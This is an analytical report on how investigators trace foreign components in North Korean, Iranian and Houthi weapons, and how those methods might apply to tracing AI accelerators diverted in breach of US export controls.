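# Tracing foreign components in seized weapons as a template for tracing diverted AI chips

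## Component tracing and controlled AI chips: the basics

Component tracing is a way to find out how a weapon's builder obtained the parts. Investigators identify the parts inside a captured or wrecked weapon, then ask their makers and sellers who received them. UN sanctions panels and private research groups use the method to learn how embargoed countries, such as North Korea and Iran, get foreign electronics. A similar problem has arisen with the chips that train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export since 2022, and its prosecutors have charged people with diverting them to China. (Diversion is the transfer of goods away from their declared buyer, place or use to an unauthorised one.) An international agreement to limit AI development, if states ever conclude one, would raise the same question of where the chips went.

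One small part shows how a trace begins. In the wreck of an Iranian Shahed 136 attack drone, recovered in Ukraine on 22 April 2023, investigators found a DC-to-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. A tracer tries to establish what such a part is, who made it, when it was made, who bought it, and who the last recorded holder was. The marks on the part usually answer the first three questions. The investigative organisation Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which published the case with Hayes (2025) in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, established that a company based in China made the converter between 9 and 15 January 2023. In little more than three months, somebody bought the converter and got it to the drone's builder, and the finished drone reached Ukraine. The converter therefore could not have come from stock hoarded before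 the war, so a working supply line must have existed in early 2023. Investigators would need to look to the maker's sales records to find out who ran it. As part of its tracing method, CAR omits the maker's name and the unique markings from its account of the find.

### The investigators

The UN Security Council attaches to some of its sanctions regimes a panel of experts, a small team that investigates breaches and reports to the Council. A panel can ask governments and companies for evidence but cannot compel them to provide it. It also needs the Council to renew its mandate. Russia vetoed the renewal for the North Korea panel in March 2024, and the panel, which had been working since 2009, closed at the end of April. The Council created comparable panels for Libya in 2011 and Yemen in 2014, and both have examined weapons that reached those conflicts in breach of arms embargoes.

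Conflict Armament Research (CAR), founded in 2011 and based in the United Kingdom, needs no Council vote, but it needs the cooperation of whoever holds the weapons. Its field teams inspect arms that security forces have recovered, that fighters have surrendered or hidden, or that insurgents still hold. CAR's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) describes how the team photographs every item, records the date and coordinates, and interviews the forces in control of it. CAR uses pictures from social media only as background, because their origin is hard to verify and they often don't show the internal and external markings that a trace requires. The team enters the markings in CAR's iTrace database, and CAR then writes to manufacturers, governments and intermediary firms.

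CAR has worked in Ukraine since 2018. Since February 2022 its teams have inspected hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons there and documented well over 12,000 components. CAR and Hayes acknowledge that this sample is skewed, because the teams see only part of what Ukraine recovers and the remnants vary greatly in condition.

### Reading the marks and asking for records

A *part number* identifies a design, so every converter of one model carries the same one. A tracer can use it to identify the component and, together with the brand, to work out whom to ask about it. A *date code* gives the time of manufacture, commonly as two digits for the year and two for the week. The code 2302, for example, would stand for the second week of 2023 (9 to 15 January), and CAR probably took its dates for the converter from a code like this. A *lot number* identifies a production batch, which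 may run to thousands of pieces and go to many buyers. Only a *serial number* is meant to identify a single item, and most small electronic components don't have one.

The brand on a chip does not always show who made it or where. Many semiconductor companies only design their products and leave manufacture to a foundry, often in another country. Some parts are also counterfeit, which CAR has confirmed with the companies whose names they bore. Wear and fire can also make the brand harder to identify. In a sample of nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones, investigators could determine the branded producer of a little over 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies headquartered outside Russia and Iran.

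Date codes are more useful when many can be compared. In August 2024 Ukrainian forces recovered a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile with almost 800 intact components. Marks on the missile showed that Russia had built it between April and June of that year. Russian parts made up 29% of the components marked as produced in 2021, 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024. This pattern fits a producer that was replacing foreign parts after the 2022 sanctions, though one missile is weak evidence about a whole industry. Production dates also help assess blame. A foreign part made before a control took effect may have been exported legally, while one made afterwards must have left the factory after the rules changed.

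To find out who bought the part, the investigator sends a *trace request*, a formal question to a manufacturer, seller or government asking who received an item with given markings. The manufacturer may name a distributor, a firm that stocks goods on its behalf. The distributor may name a reseller, which buys goods and sells them on to customers, or a broker, which arranges deals between others. The answers build up the *chain of custody*, the documented sequence of everyone who has held the item. The trace stops at the *last known custodian*, the last holder the investigator can identify from records. If the part has only a lot number, the manufacturer may only be able to list the customers who bought from that batch.

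Companies do not have to answer a private investigator such as CAR, which helps to explain its discretion. CAR did not name the companies whose brands appeared in the North Korean missile it examined in 2024, saying it was working with industry to trace the parts. It has found no evidence that the manufacturers in its sample exported missile or drone components directly to Russia after the 2022 invasion, or to Iran or North Korea. Its traces more often lead to diversion further down the supply chain.

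### AI accelerators, servers and clusters

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, especially multiplying very large tables of numbers. Other accelerators are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. The later H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, and the B200 belongs to the next generation.

Controlled AI chips are used as part of a larger assembly. The processor and its memory share a package, which is mounted on a circuit board. Commonly, eight of these units go into one server, along with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and fans. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to ten kilowatts. A smuggler will often be moving a machine of this size, and an investigator may find identifying marks on the server, on the boards and in the chips.

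Training a leading model takes far more computation than one server can handle. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of H100 time, or some 3,500 years on a single chip. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, linked by fast networks to work on the model together. At that scale, the training takes under three months. A handful of diverted accelerators therefore adds little to a country's ability to train frontier models, whereas a single diverted converter is enough to help fly a drone.

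Some customers buy the chips directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others go through distributors and resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). There are only a few major distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world. In this respect the trade resembles the one that CAR investigates.

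### US export rules since 2022

A tracer who finds an accelerator in China also has to know whether it was allowed to be there, and the rules on this have changed several times. They come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

BIS issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. According to the trade-law summary *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*, the restrictions added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods. They also required licences for items bound for supercomputers or chip production in China. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links.

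A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules. The revision took effect on 17 November 2023 and closed loopholes while keeping the licence requirement for all of China (*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The 2023 rule also requires a licence for exports to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

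Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits, but its export status changed three times in 2025. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that exports to China now required a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). The government reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August (Reuters, *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, 2025). President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue (Ruwitch, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20*, 2025). Because the government imposed the April requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, an investigator cannot determine what the law was on a given day from published regulations alone.

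The more powerful H200 followed. Trump said on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms:

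- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in or headquartered in certain countries, China and Russia among them.

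A lawfully exported H200 should therefore have a licence, a laboratory report and a named recipient on record, and an investigator could check a chip found in China against these. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but has since stopped shipping them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. Beijing has also restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

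The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies whose ultimate headquarters are in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. In one Los Angeles prosecution, described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore when neither destination required a licence.

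The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. It also requires a licence for chips that never travel to China if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

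On 5 December 2026, the BIS home page still listed the November rule first and showed no later rule on chips. Congress may add to that rule through the Chip Security Act, which negotiators were considering in November as part of the annual defence bill. The act would require exported chips to carry or come with some means of detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, points out that the March 2026 committee text allows up to a year for this and lets the Commerce Department choose the means, which might be location checks or periodic audits.

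### Where the two settings differ

The most obvious difference between drone components and AI chips is price. Many of the components in a drone cost a few dollars, so their makers have little commercial reason to record where each one ends up. An H100 has sold for tens of thousands of dollars, and a full server for several hundred thousand. Goods that expensive come with invoices, warranties and support contracts, and a missing unit is worth looking for. But the high price also gives smugglers good reason to put effort into false paperwork.

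Accelerators and servers also bear serial numbers. In principle, an investigator tracing one can ask who bought that unit, whereas a request about a converter may yield only the customers for a batch. But the serial number has to be genuine, and the investigator needs a list to check it against. American prosecutors allege that a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on servers before a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's own records show what companies have shipped over time, but its general record-keeping rules do not require companies to log what is currently on site. Without such a log, an inspector can read every label and still not know which machines are missing.

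AI chips are also harder for investigators to reach than weapon components. A missile's components land in the country it attacks, whose authorities have good reason to let investigators examine them. They may be burnt or broken, but the attacker can no longer hide them. An AI accelerator runs for years inside a guarded building, and the operator decides who enters. If the operator is the suspect, investigators need a treaty, a licence condition, a cooperative government or an informant to see even one serial number.

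Finding a part inside a weapon also shows how it was used. The Shahed's converter was in an attack drone, whatever its first buyer had told the seller. An accelerator looks the same whether it recommends videos or trains a model for an army, and the November 2026 rule makes this a practical difficulty. A data centre in Malaysia could hold every chip it declared, each with the right serial number and a complete chain of custody, and still break the rule by supplying too much computing power to a Chinese company over the internet. Hardware tracing would not detect this, because the evidence would be in the data centre's customer accounts and usage records.

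## Tracing the foreign parts in North Korean rockets and missiles

Investigators have been tracing parts from North Korean rockets and missiles since 2013, and they have published enough results to show where tracing succeeds and where it fails. The first case was the Unha-3, a three-stage rocket that North Korea launched on 12 December 2012. The rocket put a satellite into orbit, but the Security Council condemned the launch because it had banned North Korea from any launch using ballistic missile technology, whatever the payload. South Korea salvaged wreckage from the sea.

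### The Unha-3 wreckage

Members of the UN panel of experts on North Korea travelled to South Korea in April 2013 to examine the rocket debris it had recovered. According to the UN Panel of Experts (2013), North Korea had made most of the first stage itself, using four engines of the type used in its Nodong missile. The panel also found foreign sensors, pressure switches, cables and electronic devices, most of which appeared to be common commercial products.

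The UN Panel of Experts (2014) then listed 14 types of foreign part. All of them carried enough information to identify the manufacturer, but only a few had readable serial numbers. The panel asked the six governments concerned for help. Four sent detailed information, Switzerland wanted to finish its own inquiry first, and the United States had not yet replied. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) reported the Swiss and US answers. This table combines the results.

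| Part | Number | Country of manufacture | Result of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial ball bearings | 4 | Former USSR | Perhaps from the 1980s; buyer unknown |
| Temperature transmitters | 2 | United Kingdom | Maker sold them in 2011; later route unknown |
| Pressure transmitters | 5 | United Kingdom | Maker sold them in 2006 and 2010; panel traced them to a North Korean company |
| Pressure switches | 4 | Former USSR | Came out of a Scud missile |
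| Electric cable | not given | China | Buyer unknown |
| Resistor | 1 | United Kingdom | Too few identifiers to trace |
| DC-to-DC converters | 4 | Switzerland | Mass-produced and easy to buy online; Switzerland could not trace them |
| Electromagnetic interference filters | 4 | China | Buyer unknown |
| Operational amplifiers | about 30 | United States | US government had no further information |
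| Field-programmable gate array (a reconfigurable chip) | 1 | United States | US government had no further information |
| Memory chips | 2 | United States and South Korea | South Korean make dated from 2003 to 2010; too few identifiers to trace |
| Camera | 1 | China | Dated from 2008; buyer unknown |
| Video decoder | 1 | United States | US government had no further information |
| Connector between rocket stages | 1 | Former USSR | Came out of a Scud missile |

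The panel traced the supply chain of only one type of part, the pressure transmitters, which are sensors that turn a pressure reading into an electrical signal. Their British manufacturer said that Royal Team Corporation, a company registered in Taiwan, had acquired them in 2006 and 2010. The panel already knew Royal Team for illicit exports to North Korea. Royal Team told the panel that it had sold the transmitters to Korea Chonbok Trading Corporation, a North Korean firm. It made the second sale while attending a trade show in Pyongyang. The stated purpose was use in the oil industry, which was plausible because that industry does use pressure transmitters. The panel traced the transmitters no further than Korea Chonbok, at least one step short of the rocket's builders.

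The maker of the British temperature transmitters was just as easy to identify and could even give the year of sale, but the panel did not establish where the transmitters went next. The Swiss converters were even harder to trace because anyone could have bought them online. A pressure transmitter is an industrial instrument with a limited market, so its buyers were probably easier to find than those of a converter or an amplifier.

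Every manufacturer that the panel contacted denied having sold such items to North Korean entities. Companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the transmitter trace supports their denials, and the panel concluded that North Korean buyers avoid direct purchases and go through third countries or buy over the counter. The panel could request information but not compel anyone to provide it, and across all its investigations in that reporting period, it sent 64 requests to governments, companies and individuals and received 32 responses.

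### What the panel learned from uncontrolled parts

Hardly any of the 14 types was on the UN's lists of prohibited goods. The ball bearings in the fuel pumps of the four engines came closest. The missile list defined a prohibited bearing by its tolerance, inner diameter, outer diameter and width, and these bearings met only some of the four criteria. The panel added that a newer version of the list covered some connectors between rocket stages, so it might cover one more item from the wreckage. Suppliers could have sold the rest to North Korean customers without breaching any list.

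The panel still took the find as a sign of gaps in North Korea's industry, because a country that professes self-reliance was buying even mundane components abroad. It also concluded that the country's engineers could nevertheless build a working space rocket from globally sourced parts. The find also exposed a weakness in the lists. King's College London's *UN sanctions panel North Korea report shows UK companies contributed to missile programme* (2014) points out that a buyer can escape the attention of export authorities by deliberately choosing goods just below a controlled specification, and that the UN panel on Iran had made similar findings.

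The Security Council's "catch-all" provision covers any item that could contribute to a prohibited programme, whether or not a list names it, but the UN Panel of Experts knew of no case in which a state had used it to stop a transfer. In 2015 the panel advised exporters' governments to take particular care over four uncontrolled products that it had found in the wreckage: pressure switches, pressure transmitters, temperature transmitters and radial ball bearings.

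Two other cases from the same years show how much the legal status of a part affects an inquiry. In May 2013 a UN member state inspected an air shipment that its papers described as machine spare parts and relays for fishing vessels. None of the contents met the technical criteria of the prohibited lists, but the panel recognised all of them as items for Scud missiles and concluded that they were arms, which North Korea may not export. An amplifier that also fits a television cannot be identified as an arm in this way. In 2013 and 2014, South Korea found the wreckage of small reconnaissance drones on its territory. One contained a Canadian autopilot that was subject to export controls, so the manufacturer could give the panel an end-use statement, a buyer's declaration of what the goods are for, which pointed to a Chinese company. In this respect, controlled AI chips are closer to the autopilot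 than to the amplifiers. An end-use statement gives an investigator a name to start from, though the drone case shows that the goods may end up elsewhere.

### The same parts in the rocket of February 2016

North Korea launched another three-stage rocket on 7 February 2016, and investigators again obtained debris. A member state judged the rocket identical to the Unha-3, and a blue "3" from the older name was visible under newer paint. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) also reported that the first stage exploded after it separated, breaking into more than 270 fragments, and that the explosion was meant to keep others from collecting and analysing the debris. North Korea may have been more concerned with hiding its engine design, but destroying the wreckage would also have hidden its suppliers.

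Three kinds of part recurred, including ball bearings with engraved Cyrillic characters that were identical to those of 2012. If the bearings really dated from the 1980s, they could have come from the same old stock and would reveal nothing about current purchasing. The panel used the serial number on the filter from the rocket's camera to ask the Chinese manufacturer, Beijing East Exhibition High-Tech Technology, how the filter had reached North Korea, but had received no reply by the time of its report. Even a legible serial number is of little use to an investigator if the company holding the sales record does not answer.

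The pressure transmitters were the same British model as before but had come by a different route. The manufacturer's distributor in China had sold them to a company in Beijing, which sold them to another, Beijing Xinjianteng Century Technical Technology. That company said the transmitters had been sold in an electronics market and it could not identify the buyer. The panel had documented more steps than in the Unha-3 case but learned less, because the last known holder had no record of its customer, whereas Royal Team had named a North Korean firm.

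The panel took the change of route as proof that North Korea could diversify its purchasing channels even for a single component. The buyers may have abandoned the Taiwanese company because the panel had exposed it, but without a date for the Beijing sales, this is a guess. Whatever the reason, the closing of one channel did not stop North Korea from using the transmitter in its next rocket.

Tracers also depend on whoever holds the wreckage to share it. After North Korea's failed satellite launch on 31 May 2023, South Korea spent 36 days recovering debris. NK News reported that the South Korean government would not commit to sharing it with UN investigators, although it had shared debris with them ten years earlier.

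### Identifying the Kharkiv missile

On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile struck Kharkiv, Ukraine, during a Russian attack. Ukrainian investigators soon doubted that Russia had made it because the markings were unusual, the internal wires lacked the coating normal in Russian missiles, and the workmanship was crude. They moved the wreckage to Kyiv, where a CAR team examined the motor and tail on 10 and 11 January.

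In Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024), the team based its identification on four features:

- The jet vane actuators, which steer the missile by moving vanes in its exhaust, differed in size, shape and construction from those of the Iskander, the nearest Russian equivalent.
- Twenty bolts surrounded the igniter in the pattern visible in official photographs from a North Korean missile factory, the February 11 plant.
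- A barometer bore a handwritten Korean character.
- Several parts carried the number 112, which could refer either to the February 11 plant or to the year 2023 in the North Korean calendar.

The tail also measured 110 centimetres across, compared with about 95 for an Iskander. CAR concluded that the missile was North Korean and probably a KN-23 or KN-24, two related short-range types, but could not tell which from the remains.

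Three members of the UN panel inspected the same wreckage from 17 to 19 April, at Ukraine's invitation. Two of them and an independent specialist on the North Korean military later published the results in *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026). They compared the debris part by part with images that North Korean state media released after Kim Jong Un visited the February 11 plant in August 2023. In both, they found eight connecting brackets inside the rim of the motor, a ring of 45 bolts around the nozzle and the same grey fabric in the cable ducts. They looked for signs of an Iskander, such as Cyrillic script or the designation 9M723, and found none.

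Some of these comparisons are stronger than others. Published estimates of the rear diameter of this North Korean missile family range from 95 to 110 centimetres, so the width of the tail is stronger evidence against an Iskander than for a KN-23. The inspectors measured the front of the motor at about 92 centimetres, nearly identical to the 91.2 derived from a photograph of a missile in flight. But the photograph's scale was set by assuming that the missile's base was 110 centimetres wide, as measured in Kyiv, so the match confirms the missile's proportions but not its absolute size. The bolts, brackets and actuators are better evidence because their number and shape do not depend on scale. Nobody had an undamaged North Korean missile for any of these comparisons.

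### Russia's objections and the replies

Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal three weeks before the inspection. Normally the whole panel would have agreed on an account of the visit and submitted it for publication in August or September. Instead, the three experts sent their own report to the Security Council's sanctions committee on 25 April, five days before the panel closed, and somebody leaked it to Reuters.

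The Security Council discussed the dispute on 28 June 2024 at the request of France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to JURIST's *Weapons expert presents evidence to UN Security Council* (2024). Russia's ambassador noted that the three experts were from the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan. He called their report "classic made-to-order material" and said it had numerous procedural errors and logical inconsistencies. CAR's director, Jonah Leff, told the meeting that his organisation's evidence "irrefutably establishes" the missile's North Korean origin. ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine is North Korean* reports that Russia dismissed "baseless accusations" and North Korea called the meeting "an extremely brazen act".

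The ambassador had a point about procedure, since three experts from countries at odds with both Russia and North Korea did the work and their colleagues on the panel never endorsed it. Sue and colleagues reply that the inspectors followed standard practice, gathered their own measurements and photographs, and did not rely on the earlier analyses. Their article also lets readers compare many of the photographs with the North Korean images, but it is not a fully independent check, because two of its three authors took part in the inspection. CAR and the UN experts also depended on wreckage that Ukraine, a party to the war, had collected and stored. Even so, the identification is about as secure as physical evidence of this kind can make it. To fabricate the wreckage, Ukraine would have had to build a large rocket motor that reproduced dozens of details of a North Korean design, and in the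 quoted remarks the ambassador names no feature that fits a Russian missile better.

The missile's presence in Ukraine was enough to show that North Korea had breached the export ban. The inspectors concluded that Russia had also violated the ban on procuring North Korean arms if its forces controlled the missile. They could not establish for themselves who had fired it or from where, so they relied on Ukrainian trajectory data that placed the launch point inside Russia.

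### The electronics and what their date codes prove

The foreign electronics did not help to identify the missile, because Russian weapons contain similar parts. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) documented them separately, on 27 January and 1 February 2024, to find out how North Korea had obtained them. It counted more than 290 components of 50 models, most of them from the navigation system. CAR traced the marks on them to 26 companies headquartered in China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. Companies incorporated in the United States accounted for 75% of the components, European companies for 16% and Asian companies for 9%. All the components were foreign. CAR and Hayes reported in 2025 that they had still seen no evidence of North Korea making its own microchips for weapons.

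About half of the components had readable date codes, and more than three quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. From these CAR deduced that nobody could have assembled the missile before March 2023. The reasoning is simple. A finished weapon cannot be older than its newest part, so if the readable production dates are *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ, the assembly date *A* must satisfy

*A* ≥ max(*d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ).

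Suppose that three chips on a circuit board carry the date codes 2130, 2218 and 2310. The newest was made in the tenth week of 2023, which began on 6 March, so the board can't have been made before then. The two older chips are consistent with this, since manufacturers routinely use parts from stock. Any unreadable codes could only move the earliest possible date later. The strike took place on 2 January 2024, so North Korea must have assembled the missile, and Russia must have received and fired it, within about ten months.

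The method can give a wrong date if an investigator misreads a worn code, a counterfeiter printed a false one, or a technician replaced a part after the weapon was finished. A date that rests on a single component is therefore much weaker than one supported by several components from different makers. An investigator could also estimate an AI server's age from the date codes on its hundreds of ordinary components, even if somebody had swapped the serial-number labels. Repairs would be the main difficulty, because data centres replace failed power supplies and boards, and the newest code might only give the date of the last repair.

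North Korea's own marks narrow the period further. Its Juche calendar starts in 1912, so year 112 is 2023. The UN experts found the numbers "112 0801" and "1120901" on parts of the motor and steering system. The panel had earlier read "102 1 4" on other North Korean missile parts as 4 January 2013, and on the same reading the new numbers mean 1 August and 1 September 2023. If these are production dates, the missile struck only four months after a motor part was made. CAR had at first left open whether 112 meant the year or the factory. Later, actuators in the wreckage of a missile that struck on 18 August 2024 had the number 113, which makes sense as the following year but not as the name of the same factory.

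The date rule also shows a mistake in the 2026 article. Sue and colleagues write that foreign components seen in Kyiv dated from as recently as 2023 and 2024. A missile that landed on 2 January 2024 could hardly contain a part made that year, and CAR's September 2024 report, one of the sources they cite for this, covers missiles fired in the summer of 2024.

Brand names need similar caution. The UN experts noted bearings with a well-known manufacturer's marks, but the manufacturer told them that an unrelated company in another jurisdiction had made the bearings. Some capacitors bore the name "Rnboycan", an imitation of the Japanese brand Rubycon, which has announced that it does not make products with this label. A genuine manufacturer has no sales record for a counterfeit, so investigators cannot trace the part through that company. Sue and colleagues add that some counterfeits might come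 from North Korea, which has its own semiconductor plants.

### From 75% to 48% American marks

CAR's later data show a much lower American share. CAR and Hayes found the marks of US-owned companies on 48% of the components documented in "both Iranian UAVs and North Korean ballistic missiles" up to April 2025. They do not explain why this is lower than the 75% found in the Kharkiv missile, but the earlier figure comes from a single missile, mostly from its navigation system, while the later one covers several missiles and dozens of Iranian drones.

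If CAR pooled all these components, the drones could account for the whole drop. Suppose the pool held the 290 components from Kharkiv and 2,000 from drones, roughly the size of CAR's published drone sample. If 75% of the missile components and 44% of the drone components had American marks, the combined share would be 48%, even with no change in the North Korean missiles. The wording could also mean that the share was 48% in each group, and then the later missiles must have contained a smaller share of American parts than the first. Until CAR publishes separate figures, the drop is not evidence that North Korea has turned away from American brands.

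Such percentages also depend on whether the investigator counts individual components or distinct models. The Kharkiv missile had nearly six components for every model. If the investigator counts every component, a cheap part that appears 30 times on a board counts 30 times as much as the processor beside it. In the Unha-3 list, American makers supplied more than half of the roughly 60 individual pieces, almost entirely because of the 30 amplifiers, but only three or four of the 14 types. The number of types matters more for tracing because each type is a separate product with its own sellers to question.

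### Later missiles and the end of the UN panel

CAR has continued to find recent production dates. *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (Conflict Armament Research, 2024) describes the remnants of four missiles from attacks between 30 July and 18 August 2024, including the one with the 113 mark. That missile was built, shipped and fired within eight months. Leff told the Security Council in December that this was the first public evidence of production and use within months rather than years, according to The Kyiv Independent's *North Korea producing missiles for Russia's use in Ukraine within months*. CAR's date limits for the Kharkiv missile had already implied a gap of no more than ten months, but CAR had no production mark that it could read with confidence.

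Ukrainian officials separately examined other wreckage and showed CNN its guidance systems, which contained critical components from nine Western manufacturers, some made as recently as 2023 (Ukrinform, *N. Korean missiles launched by Russia containing components made in U.S., Europe*). By April 2025, CAR had documented ten KN-23 or KN-24 missiles and traced European parts in three of them to a distributor in Hong Kong.

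The legal status of these finds is also clearer than that of the Unha-3 parts. In 2016 the Security Council made the catch-all provision binding, so supplying an unlisted component for a North Korean missile can now breach sanctions. Sue and colleagues go further and count the foreign components in the Kharkiv missile as a violation by North Korea itself, in addition to its export of the weapon.

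The UN panel that followed up such violations no longer exists, and a group of states has set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in its place. By March 2026 the team had issued two reports, one on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and one on North Korean cyber operations and IT workers. Sue and colleagues warn that the number of violations will probably grow unless governments treat the team's findings as seriously as they treated the panel's. They also expect North Korea to use the trade routes that Russia has built since 2022 to evade Western sanctions. Customs officers in a transit country may then be unable to tell whether a crate of electronics is going to a Russian factory, which their own law may allow, or to a North Korean one, which UN sanctions forbid.

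## Tracing weapons in Yemen and Libya

The UN panel on North Korea usually started from one part and asked its maker who had bought it. In Yemen, investigators have often learned more by comparing the weapons they recover with each other and with weapons known to be Iranian. In Libya, they have more often found complete weapons with serial numbers, which a manufacturing state can look up in its sales records.

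The Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, have been under a UN arms embargo since April 2015. They say they build their own drones and missiles. If they do, the weapons might contain only ordinary traded parts, whereas a finished weapon from abroad means somebody broke the embargo.

### Seven drones and one engine

On 26 February 2017 the Houthis displayed four drones they said they had designed and made themselves. One was the Qasef-1, a small attack drone they had been crashing into the radars of the Saudi-led coalition's air-defence batteries. In *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017), Conflict Armament Research tested this claim against seven Qasef-1s and one engine held by the Presidential Guard of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One drone had crash-landed near Aden's airport. The Guard had found the other six, partly assembled, on a truck in Marib governorate,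 and had recovered the engine after an attack in the same area.

The Qasef-1 was nearly identical in design to the Ababil-II family of drones made by the Iranian company HESA. Its serial numbers also began with "22-", the prefix on Iranian Ababil-II variants. Handwritten numbers on the components inside each drone corresponded to the number printed on its fuselage and wings.

The numbers also connect the drone from Aden with the truck in Marib. Each drone had a second code beginning with A or B, which CAR took to mean that the drones had arrived in two batches. The Aden drone, number 22-122-39, had an A code. Three of the drones on the truck, numbers 22-122-33, 22-122-34 and 22-122-38, had B codes. Numbers 38 and 39 were therefore made one after the other but apparently reached Yemen in different consignments, as one would expect if a factory was supplying a customer in batches. The other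 three drones on the truck had numbers in a different format, such as 22-1721, and fit the sequence less neatly.

Consecutive numbers cannot show where the drones were made, because a Houthi workshop could also have numbered its drones in order. CAR concluded that they were made in Iran based on their design, the prefix and the truck's reported route from Oman, a known smuggling route. CAR did not observe the truck's route itself but relied on accounts from the UAE's side, and the UAE was at war with the Houthis.

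### The gyroscopes

Each of the seven drones contained a gyroscope, a device that helps keep an aircraft on course. All seven gyroscopes were the same model, marked V10, with no maker's name. Their serial numbers were 1233, 1768, 2076, 2099, 2109, 2216 and 2218. An eighth V10, number 2301, came from an Ababil-3, an Iranian surveillance drone that Islamic State fighters had taken from an Iranian-backed force in Iraq.

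The serial number of the nearest Yemeni gyroscope is 83 away from that of the Iraqi one. A specialist quoted in Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone’s body* assumed from this that one purchase order, presumably Iran's, had covered all eight gyroscopes. The numbers suggest only that a single manufacturer made them, since a manufacturer can sell neighbouring units to different customers.

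The strength of the small gap as evidence also depends on how many V10s exist, which nobody outside the factory knows. If the manufacturer had made 2,500, numbered from 1, about a quarter of them would be within 83 numbers of at least one of the seven from Yemen. If it had made 10,000, only about 6% would. The gap is therefore modest evidence by itself. The part's rarity is stronger evidence, since the published examples come from Iranian drones or drones of Iranian design. A related version, the V9, was found in the drones that struck the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq in September 2019, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Devices Found in Houthi Missiles, Drones Link Iran to Attacks*.

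CAR took the Iraqi gyroscope's number from a photograph on Twitter of an item that Islamic State had put on display. CAR normally uses such pictures only as background, but the comparison with a drone known to be Iranian depends on this one. Islamic State had no obvious reason to invent a four-digit number that would match drones in Yemen, but nobody could check the gyroscope itself.

### Two engines and their makers

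The engine led to a manufacturer in each of the next two cases, with very different results. The Qasef-1's engine was a two-cylinder petrol model branded DLE, from the Chinese company Mile HaoXiang Technology. CAR sent a trace request on 9 November 2016 and received an answer within two weeks. The company kept contact details for its official dealers but no records of end users or serial numbers, so CAR could learn nothing from the engine's serial number. Shops on eBay, Alibaba and Taobao also sold the company's engines. The company added that this engine might be counterfeit, because genuine ones have no air intake tubes.

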